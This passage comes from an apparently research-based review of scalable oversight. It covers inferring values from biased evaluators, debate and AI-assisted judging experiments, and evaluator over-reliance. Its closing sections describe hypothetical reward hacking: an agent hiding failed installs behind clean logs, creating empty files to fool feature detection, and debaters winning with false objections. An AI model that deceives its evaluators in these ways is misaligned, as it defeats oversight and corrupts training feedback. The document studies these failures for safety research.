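The same researchers tested whether an algorithm could learn a person's biases instead of assuming them. Because of the impossibility result, they had to assume something. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and then tested two further assumptions separately:

- **Known rewards.** The algorithm knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. It learns how they plan from those tasks, then uses this to infer what they want in the others.
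- **Near-optimal planning.** The algorithm doesn't know what the person wants in any task, but assumes that they plan fairly well. It starts with a model of a perfect planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

They tested both methods on simulated people, called demonstrators, who moved around 14-by-14 grids. Seven squares in each grid carried rewards or penalties, and a move sometimes took the demonstrator in the wrong direction. One demonstrator planned perfectly. Two were impatient, but only one of them was aware of the temptations ahead. Of the other three, one looked only a few steps ahead, one was too confident that its moves would succeed, and one was not confident enough. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose actions partly at random, making twelve demonstrators in all.

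The algorithms had 8,000 demonstrations. When the rewards for 7,000 of them were known, the algorithms used those to learn how the demonstrator planned, then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. They modelled the demonstrator's planner with a neural network designed to imitate planning. The researchers then calculated the best policy for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward it earned.

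| Method | Six noise-free demonstrators | Six noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann-rational planning | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learning the bias with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learning the bias from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner in place of the network | 96% | 48% | 72% |

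On average, both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions. But the gain from learning the bias was small compared with the loss from using a neural network, which only approximates planning. When the demonstrator planned perfectly, an exact planner earned 98% of the maximum, while the learning methods earned between 86% and 89%. The exact planner also did better on all five noise-free biased demonstrators, even though it had no model of their biases.

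This comparison reverses when the demonstrators are noisy. The exact planner earned less than 9% of the maximum on two of them, and the learning methods did far better on average. The experiment therefore shows that a flexible model can lose more through its own inaccuracy than it gains by representing a bias, at least when the demonstrator makes few random mistakes, but not that learning about people's errors is pointless. The researchers conclude that AI systems will need to combine learning from data with existing knowledge of human biases.

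The assumption of near-optimal planning was essential. Without the near-optimal start, the second method earned only 3% of the maximum, yet it made better predictions. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 64% for the version with the near-optimal start. The exact planner inferred the rewards best but predicted only 26% of the actions, partly because several actions are often equally good. This illustrates Christiano's point, because the algorithm that best predicted the demonstrator had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted.

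These were simulated people with one bias each, and the researchers admit that their assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is a strong one. Real people may have habits and shortcuts that apply only in some situations.

### How wrong can the belief model be?

A developer who can't learn the evaluator's beliefs exactly needs to know how much an error would matter. Let q be the probability that the developer thinks the evaluator assigns to a failure when they see a clean log. Visible errors still show that a failure is worth −10. The clean log's score of 6 then gives the value of a working install:

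(1 − q) × r₁ − 10q = 6, so r₁ = 16 / (1 − q) − 10

The inferred value determines when the agent will risk an install. Since leaving the computer alone is worth 0, the agent should run the installer only if the chance of success is more than 10 / (r₁ + 10).

| Assumed q | Inferred value of a working install | Agent runs the installer if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.8 | 56% |
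| 0.2 (correct) | 10 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 22 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 70 | 13% |

If the developer assumes 0.1, the agent is slightly too cautious. If the developer assumes 0.8, the agent will run an installer that has a one in five chance of working, for an average true value of −6. All four rows reproduce both of the evaluator's scores exactly, so more feedback on these two logs would not reveal the mistake, but another kind of observation could. If the evaluator watches the program run and scores that at 10, only a q of 0.2 fits all three scores.

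Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the belief model lead to only small errors in the inferred values, provided that the correct model leaves no ambiguity. Let G be the list of true values of the possible histories, G̃ the list that the algorithm infers, and ρ the maximum size of the error in the belief matrix B. If ρ is small enough, then

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · C

where the bars measure the size of a list and C is a number that depends only on B. The algorithm chooses the values whose predicted scores, under the mistaken beliefs, come as close as possible to the evaluator's actual scores. The theorem also limits how much true value an agent loses by acting on the inferred values.

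This is less reassuring when C is large, which happens when the evaluator's beliefs come close to leaving an ambiguity. Suppose a suspicious evaluator with the same values, (10, −10), thinks that a clean log hides a failure 80% of the time. They score it at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6. A clean log and a visible error give this evaluator fairly similar beliefs, so the scores contain less information about the value of success. If the developer assumes 0.9 instead of 0.8, they infer that a working install is worth 30 instead of 10. If they make the same error of 0.1 with the trusting evaluator, assuming 0.3 instead of 0.2, they infer a value of about 13.

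### Wrong models of how people choose

The theorem about beliefs assumes that the developer knows how the evaluator turns beliefs into scores, but that part of the model will be wrong too. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. They conclude that removing every error from such models will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

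Researchers disagree about how much the remaining errors matter. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), by the same two researchers, analyses the standard models, including perfect and Boltzmann-rational choice, and finds that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. It also cites work by Freedman and colleagues, who showed that being wrong about which options a person was choosing between can be catastrophic.

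Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion but begin with a similar warning. They consider tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, and use KL divergence to measure how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's. However small this divergence must be in every situation, they can construct a person whose values the algorithm gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

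The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data. For example, the person would be unusually likely to turn the wheel by precisely the angle that the algorithm happened to observe, but not by a slightly different angle. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice. They exclude such cases by assuming that choice probabilities respond smoothly to values, a condition known as strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. They then prove that

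average squared error in the values ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

where c is larger the more sharply the choice probabilities respond to changes in values. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error, although one has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the guaranteed error in the values themselves.

In their experiments with simulated biases and with data from real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred rewards. However, the theorem assumes that the data would identify the right values if the model were correct. They also describe an exception, a simple navigation task in which smoothness fails. The result supports error modelling in well-behaved cases, but a developer would first have to show that their case is one of them.

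### When irrationality helps

The type of error can matter more than its size. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with a range of biases, including impatience, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and measured how much an algorithm could learn about what these people wanted. Assuming that a biased person was Boltzmann-rational could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and relying on the algorithm's prior.

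An algorithm with the right model of people's biases could learn more about their preferences from biased people than from rational ones. In small random environments, this was true of every type of bias at some strength, except a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. Another simulation had drivers with four possible sets of preferences merging into traffic. Far-sighted drivers merged in much the same way whatever they preferred, so watching them removed less than 1% of the algorithm's uncertainty about their preferences. The most short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged, so watching them removed about half of the uncertainty.

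An algorithm that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better in many cases than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. It also did better when it modelled a short-sighted person with the wrong kind of short-sightedness. Chan and colleagues suggest that it is probably easier to learn how people are irrational than to make them act rationally. If that is right, it favours error modelling over amplified oversight, but their simulations could not test it because they included no attempt to make anyone more rational.

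They used simulations partly because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences. Researchers could ask people what they want, but would need a theory of people's errors to interpret the answers. The impossibility result therefore affects experiments as well as algorithms. An experiment can show that an error model predicts people's choices, or that people later endorse what the algorithm inferred, but neither finding proves that the inferred values are correct without a further assumption.

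### A model that only has to cover the truth

Developers don't know which features an evaluator thinks in terms of, let alone how strongly the evaluator believes in each, so Lang and Forré ask whether a different model could give the right answer. They say that one belief model covers another if, for any values the evaluator might have, the first model contains a list of values that gives every behaviour the same true value and every observation the same apparent value.

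Suppose the evaluator thinks only of working and failed installs, but the developer's model distinguishes failures caused by a missing library from failures caused by a full disk. The developer can recover the evaluator's features by adding the two kinds of failure together. If the model represents the belief about a clean log as (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), this gives (0.8, 0.2), which matches the evaluator's belief. The split (0.8, 0.05, 0.15) would work equally well, so the developer doesn't need to know how the evaluator would divide the failures. Lang and Forré prove that the developer's model covers the evaluator's if a linear translation like this one works for both the real features and the believed ones.

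If the covering model leaves no ambiguity, the algorithm will infer the correct value of every behaviour. But a more detailed model needs more feedback. The developer's model has three unknown values, but two kinds of log provide only two equations. The developer must either show evaluators logs that distinguish the two causes of failure or assume in advance that evaluators dislike both equally. In general, the covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the evaluator's own model would.

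### Using a language model to represent the evaluator's beliefs

Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data, such as a language model. Researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to linear patterns in these networks' internal activity. A sufficiently capable network might therefore contain every feature an evaluator cares about, so nobody would need to list them.

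1. One version of the network reads what the evaluator saw. Its internal activity represents what the evaluator believes, b(o).
2. The developer fits a list of weights that predicts the evaluator's scores from this activity. These weights act as r.
3. Another version of the network reads everything the AI did. Its internal activity represents the real features, f(x).
4. The developer applies the same weights to this activity and trains the AI on the resulting score.

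A translation between the network's features and the evaluator's has to exist, but nobody has to find it. The third step also needs a network that can recognise the real features. For example, if the evaluator cares whether a difficult proof is correct, the network has to be able to distinguish a correct proof from an incorrect one. This requirement is easier to meet than it was when Lang and Forré wrote in 2025, because AI systems have since become much better at mathematics.

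The first step is the weakest, and Lang and Forré call it the most speculative. It requires the network to share the evaluator's blind spots. Suppose an odd timestamp in an otherwise clean log leads the network to correctly represent the install as failed, but the evaluator misses the timestamp and gives the log a 6. The weights will then assign 6 to failures, which is the same mistake as in ordinary RLHF.

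Lang and Forré propose three ways to obtain a network with the same blind spots as the evaluator. The simplest is to choose tasks in which the evaluator lacks information but not ability, and to hide the same information from the network. If a log contains no trace of a failure, even a network more capable than the evaluator will not find one. This is ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model is given only the information the evaluator had while it is trained on their feedback. This seems the most practical option, but it doesn't help when the evaluator has all the information and misunderstands it.

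For those cases, Lang and Forré suggest instructing the network to think about its input as a typical human evaluator would, or training it further to do so. Language models can imitate particular people in writing, but the method also needs their internal activity to imitate the person's thinking. The evidence they cite for this is mixed. In some studies, researchers could tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true even when the model's output was false. A network could likewise imitate a mistaken evaluator while still representing the truth internally, and the weights might then apply to its representation of the truth. But another group trained a model to predict how people behave in psychology experiments, and found that its internal activity could predict the brain activity of people doing the same task.

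The third suggestion is to use a version of the same network from earlier in training. It would be less capable, so it might miss what the evaluator misses. But there is no obvious reason for its mistakes to match a person's. It might fail to understand a sentence that any evaluator could follow, yet spot a coding error that most of them would miss.

### Who decides what counts as an error?

Suppose evaluators consistently score a long answer 2 points higher than a short one that is equally accurate. They may like detail and value the extra length at 2 points. Or they may value only accuracy, at 10 points per unit, and wrongly believe that the long answer is more accurate by 0.2 units. Both explanations predict the same scores, but the AI should write longer answers only if the first is correct.

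One could show the evaluator that the answers are equally accurate and see whether the preference disappears. If it does, it probably came from a false belief. But this test makes the normative assumption that people's preferences count for more once they are better informed. Few people would object to this when the new information is a plain fact, such as whether a program runs.

Calling a choice an error is harder to defend when the person was not mistaken about any fact. In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but gives in to temptation at a donut shop, knowing where she is and what she is buying. Calling the donuts a mistake means favoring the preference she had when she set out over the one she had at the shop. She might disagree, and no observation would prove her wrong.

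Armstrong and Mindermann collect evidence that people's views about rationality are not stable enough to decide such cases. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after the experimenters argued for one of the answers. The order of questions can also change what people say about their values. An error model based on people's judgements of their own mistakes would therefore depend partly on who asked them and how.

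The developer settles these questions by choosing an error model, whether or not they realise it. The AI may then act against what an evaluator explicitly said. In the install example, the evaluator approves of a clean log and the AI learns to avoid the hidden failure behind it. This is easy to justify, since the evaluator would almost certainly agree if they saw the broken program. But an evaluator who really does like long answers would not agree that their preference was a mistake. If the error model also treats their complaint as a mistake, they have no way to correct it.

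The choice of error model even affects what counts as manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where they act badly by the standard of their own reward function. But under an error model in which people's actions always match what they want, nobody acts badly by that standard, so no AI could count as manipulating them. A developer who takes all feedback literally has also adopted an error model, one in which people make no errors.

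## Do evaluators judge better with AI help?

Amplified oversight assumes that people judge AI work more accurately when AI helps them. Researchers usually test this with questions whose answers they already know, comparing how often people who judge alone are right with how often people who get AI help are. In recent experiments, people with help have often been more accurate than people without it, but rarely more accurate than the AI alone. Some kinds of help have made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

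The comparison with the AI alone matters because evaluators can easily defer to it. If an AI is right three times in four, a person who accepts every answer scores 75% without checking anything, but approving every answer can't teach the AI to do better.

### What a fair test requires

A test of AI help needs a gap in ability between the judge and the AI, since help has little to add if the judge can already do the task. The AI must also make some mistakes, or the judge could do best by always agreeing with it, and the researchers need answers they can trust to score the judge against. These requirements become harder to meet together as models improve. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than forty sets of test questions for *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* and kept eight, often rejecting the others because current models had near-perfect scores on them.

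Early debate experiments often created the gap between debaters and judge by hiding a long text from the judge, who had to answer a question about it using the debaters' arguments and quotations. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that people who could not see the text judged better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. Khan and colleagues showed in 2024 that debates between language models could also help weaker judges in this setting, and that more persuasive debaters helped more.

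When a text is hidden from the judge, the judge lacks facts that the debaters have, and a quotation can supply them. Hidden-text experiments therefore don't test cases in which the judge has all the information but misunderstands it, as can happen with a difficult proof. Debate helped less when judges could read the text too. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take this as a sign that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had found that when nothing was hidden from judges that were weak language models, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

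Other studies rely on gaps in knowledge or ability, asking lay people about surgery or an invented language, or having a weak model judge a stronger one. The early work on AI critics also relied on such gaps. Saunders and colleagues found that AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues found the same for code. But Jain and colleagues point out that people working with the code critic did not outperform the critic alone.

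The result also depends on what debate is compared with. Many studies use "consultancy", in which one AI argues for an answer the researchers assign, which is false half the time. A judge who always trusts this AI is right only half the time, so a protocol can look good just by discouraging trust. In "open consultancy", the AI argues for the answer it would have given anyway, so a judge who always trusts it is right as often as the AI is. This makes open consultancy harder to beat. It is also closer to real use, since developers rarely want an AI to defend an answer it would reject.

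### Checking or deferring?

Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the transcripts and found signs of a simpler strategy, in which people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

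This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 55%. The model gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest, they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%. But they catch the model's errors only on questions they could already answer themselves. The advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

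In a test of factual knowledge, conversations that led to a correct answer contained 4.5 messages from the person on average, and those that led to a wrong answer contained 5.6, according to the 2026 conference version of the paper by Recchia and colleagues. People did best when they sent no messages. The same pattern appeared when the study was repeated with a stronger model. It did not appear for questions about long stories, which participants could seldom answer from their own knowledge because they had no time to read the stories in full. People may have asked more about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless, but it does weaken the claim that cross-examination produced the gain.

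Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on topics that participants were unlikely to know. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They gave an answer, questioned GPT-3.5 freely, and answered again. The researchers had told them that the model was usually right, and had chosen the questions so that its first answer was right on three of the four. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's first answer every time.

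Half of the evaluators first read the model's arguments for both options, as in a debate with one turn per side. This group scored 73% and the others 69%, but its improvement was not significantly larger. It did significantly better on questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

In 72 cases, the model's first answer was wrong but the participant's final answer was right. In 20 of these, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants had caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that these strategies would not work on a competently deceptive model, or on one whose mistakes were consistent.

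People had much more time in the second experiment. A group of 106 freelancers answered 48 such questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. All of them saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. The lists did not help, as people who had them scored 73% and the rest scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert.

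After doing their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Paying the later participants $15 for each correct answer did not remove this effect. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour evidence for what they already believe. A wrong answer usually contains some true claims, and people may have gained confidence in the conclusion each time one of those claims checked out. Participants' research still had some value, because their confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right.

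Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. But their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the difference in spread suggests that seeing an AI's answers pulls people towards the AI's level of accuracy, making the best researchers less accurate.

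These protocols were simple, and Recchia and colleagues say their results provide little evidence about the promise of amplified oversight in general. But the bias could affect more elaborate protocols too, because an evaluator who expects a capable AI to be right leans towards its answer before any critique or debate begins. This could happen even if nobody shows them the answer, for example when they have to judge whether an AI is truthfully claiming to be aligned.

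### Evidence without a verdict

One way to reduce this bias is to show people less of the AI's work. Jain and colleagues tried this at Google DeepMind on a fact-checking task with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. Their AI rater, a version of Gemini trained for the task, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. The researchers took the most common verdict and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

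The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote among several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were more accurate (71.3% compared with 60.5%). Using human verdicts for those sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They then tested nine kinds of help, each with a separate group of about 70 people, and compared these groups with one that had no help. The table shows how often individual raters in three of the ten groups were right about the 280 difficult sentences. The approximate figure is calculated from the others in its row.

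| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right and badly when it was wrong. This over-reliance cancelled out most of the benefit. Showing raters the AI's confidence or offering them double pay for accurate work did not prevent it. Only search results and evidence significantly improved accuracy on these sentences. They helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because an AI can find the right web page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

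Another group saw two complete analyses, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This resembled a debate with one turn per side. These raters didn't over-rely on the AI, but they also didn't benefit when it was right. They scored 64.9%, slightly below the group with no help. Jain and colleagues point out obvious weaknesses in their debate. The AI had no training in arguing both sides, and raters had to read twice as much text as any other group, so they may have ignored it.

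In a larger experiment with evidence only, majority votes were correct on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Routing and evidence together were therefore more accurate than either the people or the AI alone. The gain might be smaller on new sentences, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same data they used to measure accuracy. Some of the raters also had practice by then.

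Practice also made the help less useful. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted individuals judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences. Help that included the AI's verdicts and confidence now made people less accurate than no help.

### Losing people's corrections

Two studies in 2026 tried to extend these gains beyond fact-checking. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had more than 420 people answer questions from nine sources on scientific knowledge, long texts, facts and the detection of deception. With one source that the AI had almost mastered excluded, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and majority votes of people scored 49.9%. Routing questions between the AI and people raised the score to only 69.3%, a gain far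 too small for the study to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was of little use in identifying them. On the deception tasks, its confidence predicted its errors no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. They gained 17 percentage points on questions the AI got right but only 5 on those it got wrong, and the 5-point gain could be due to chance.

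In the other, the AI split each question into subtasks and gave people the ones it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and lowered it by 42 points on graduate-level science, although there were few questions of each type. It did not help people detect deception. When people had to judge whether an AI was acting suspiciously in a conversation, the subtasks were about the conversation's topic, such as gardening, and none were about whether the AI was being deceptive. Leike and colleagues had warned of this sort of omission in recursive reward modelling.

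Shi and colleagues studied tasks relevant to AI safety, such as spotting lies, sabotage and unsafe plans, on which people and AI were more evenly matched. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Groups of three people voting together were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong. A perfect router, which picks the correct answer whenever either side gives it, would therefore score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

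Some of that potential is illusory, because a person guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would also be right on half of the items the AI gets wrong. But people did add something that a second model did not. On the held-out test items, a perfect router between Sonnet and Gemini would have scored 74.9%, while pairing either model with people would have scored at least 78.1%.

Real routers achieved almost none of this. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human–AI pairing, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone, even with the routing rule that turned out best for each combination.

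AI help also led people to correct fewer of the AI's mistakes. One set of raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a reason, and another worked through subtasks with Gemini. Sonnet got about 35 of every 100 items wrong. Unassisted groups were right on about 13 of those 35, while groups that had seen Sonnet's suggestions were right on only about 7. Among people who worked through subtasks, corrections of Gemini's errors fell by a similar proportion. Both sets became more accurate where the AI was right, so overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% and 64.5%.

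When Sonnet's top suggestion in a lie-detection task was wrong, the right answer was often elsewhere on its list. In those cases, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time, even though they weren't shown which suggestion ranked first. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons are observational, so something other than the help may explain part of these changes.

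These lost corrections matter for training because this kind of help moves the evaluator's beliefs towards the AI's account of what happened, which improves the feedback only when the AI is right. Shi and colleagues suggest showing evidence without a verdict, as Jain and colleagues did, or asking people to make their own judgement before they see the AI's advice.

### Debates with people who start out wrong

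Debate has shown more promise in a recent experiment on changing people's minds. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. They arranged the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. In the main experiment, each participant chose between a true and a false statement on the topic, read a debate about them, and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which spoke three times each in at most 100 words. They had no access to text hidden from the participant.

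Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. For people who instead heard from a single adviser with an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The 16-point rise somewhat overstates the advantage of arguing for the true answer. Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy, so a group that starts at 41% would improve even if the debate merely confused everyone into guessing. Only the 7.6 points above 50% suggest that true arguments were more convincing. People were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

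When groups voted, with each vote weighted by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other judges did not improve on the conclusions people had reached on their own. Among all the people who read a debate about their own question, 61% of verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Just over a quarter of the verdicts were that confident.

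Debate may have done better here than in the fact-checking study because the exchanges were short and the model was stronger. However, the two studies tested different things. Carro and colleagues assigned the debaters' sides, so their experiment tests whether debate can correct people's beliefs, not whether people's verdicts are more accurate than the answers Claude would have given by itself. Recchia and colleagues' first experiment did compare people with the AI alone, and people were less accurate.

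### Language models in place of human judges

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a weaker model to judge a stronger one. Carro and colleagues, for example, analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. Results with model judges are useful because developers already use models to score outputs during training. They can also show whether a weak judge can use good arguments. But they can't show how people respond to persuasion, boredom or a long text, and a judge model may overlook the same things as the model it is judging.

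The model judges in this study did not behave like people. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance, and that of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 already answered most of the questions correctly without the debates, so the gap between judge and debater was small on these questions. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold false beliefs about the topics. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. How much this reveals about persuasion is unclear, because a model that keeps its false belief may be following its instructions.

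Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a weak model judge a strong model's solutions. The strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A second copy of the strong model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the whole exchange, then decided whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition, open consultancy, had no critic.

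The performance measure was macro-F1, which averages separate scores for identifying correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table shows how much adding a critic changed macro-F1, in percentage points.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
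| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither was true of the other two pairs. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues cannot tell whether the critic's advantage, the judge's checking or the models' general ability explains the success.

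Where the critic helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions without rejecting noticeably more of the correct ones. This helps training because approving a wrong solution rewards the AI for bad work. A single critique was enough, since letting the two sides reply to each other changed no more than 6% of the verdicts. This favours a simple critic over a longer debate for producing one label per task.

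In the successful pairs, the judges' scores were also within 3 points of the critic's own, so developers could have obtained labels of nearly the same quality by using the critic's verdicts directly. The main reason to keep a separate judge is to catch a critic that is mistaken or dishonest, but these critics had not been trained to persuade the judge.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Most of these studies measure whether the judge reached the right verdict. A judge who rejects a faulty proof because of an imaginary flaw gets the same credit as one who finds the real flaw. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue that we can't be confident such judgements will stay accurate on harder problems. *FindTheFlaws* contains five collections of questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other specialised subjects, with detailed solutions. For most of the flawed solutions,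 experts recorded what was wrong, so researchers can test whether a judge found the actual error. One set of programming examples consists of arguments that correctly classify a program as right or wrong but fail to identify its real errors.

Records like these would help researchers interpret a fall in accuracy on harder questions. Judges might be struggling to follow honest arguments and making mistakes that favour neither side. Or debaters might be winning with false objections, in which case training on the verdicts would reward dishonesty. Accuracy could fall equally in both cases, but researchers could tell them apart by checking whether the objections that persuaded the judge matched errors that experts had marked.

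## What happens when an AI is trained against an imperfect evaluator

Most experiments on AI assistance for evaluators measure how well people or models judge the outputs of an AI that wasn't trained to win their approval. Training an AI against an evaluator changes its outputs, because the AI learns to produce more of whatever the evaluator scores highly, including whatever the evaluator overrates. An evaluator error that affects one output in a thousand before training can therefore affect most outputs afterwards.

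Suppose again that an agent works on computers where no install can succeed, so the best policy is to leave every computer alone. The agent mostly does so, but on one computer in a thousand it runs the installer and hides the failure. The reward model correctly scores the untouched computers at 0 but scores hidden failures at 6 instead of −10. Its average error is only 16/1,000, or 0.016 points. But hiding a failure gets the highest available score, so training teaches the agent to do it every time. The average error then rises to 16 points, and the agent's regret, the true value it loses compared with the best policy, is 10.

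*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) shows that low error in a learned reward function during training does not guarantee low regret. Lang and Forré explain that optimising the policy changes which behaviours occur, so regret can increase even if the reward function seemed accurate beforehand.

An AI that searches for the highest score tends to find a behaviour that the reward model overrates, even if the model's errors aren't biased towards high or low scores. Suppose 100 behaviours are all worth 0, and the reward model's scores are off by random amounts, typically about 1 point. The highest score will be about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 behaviours, it will be about 3.9, so a longer search tends to find a larger overestimate.

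### What training can exploit

Amplified oversight reduces the evaluator's errors, but some remain. For example, a judge may wrongly believe that a program must run if its main files are present. Before training, that belief may decide only one in 100 debates about software installations. A defender trained to win will learn to mention the files in every debate it would otherwise lose, so the judge may then be wrong much more often.

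Under error modelling, the agent's reward is f(x)·r, where f is the features its behaviour really has. The agent gains nothing by fooling the evaluator, but it can gain by fooling the system that works out f. If that system counts an install as working because the right files exist, training may teach the agent to create empty files with the right names.

The model of the evaluator's beliefs can also go out of date. Suppose training makes the agent end its logs with "all checks complete", which raises the evaluator's confidence in a clean log from 0.8 to 0.95. The evaluator's score for a clean log then rises from 6 to 9. An algorithm that still assumes 0.8 will infer that a working install is worth 13.75 instead of 10, and the agent will run the installer too readily.

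Lang and Forré point out that the learned values are fitted to what the evaluator believes about old behaviour, then applied first to what really happened and then to new behaviour. Their theory describes how much information the feedback contains, but they leave to future work how much regret an agent might have after training on it.

### Higher approval without better answers

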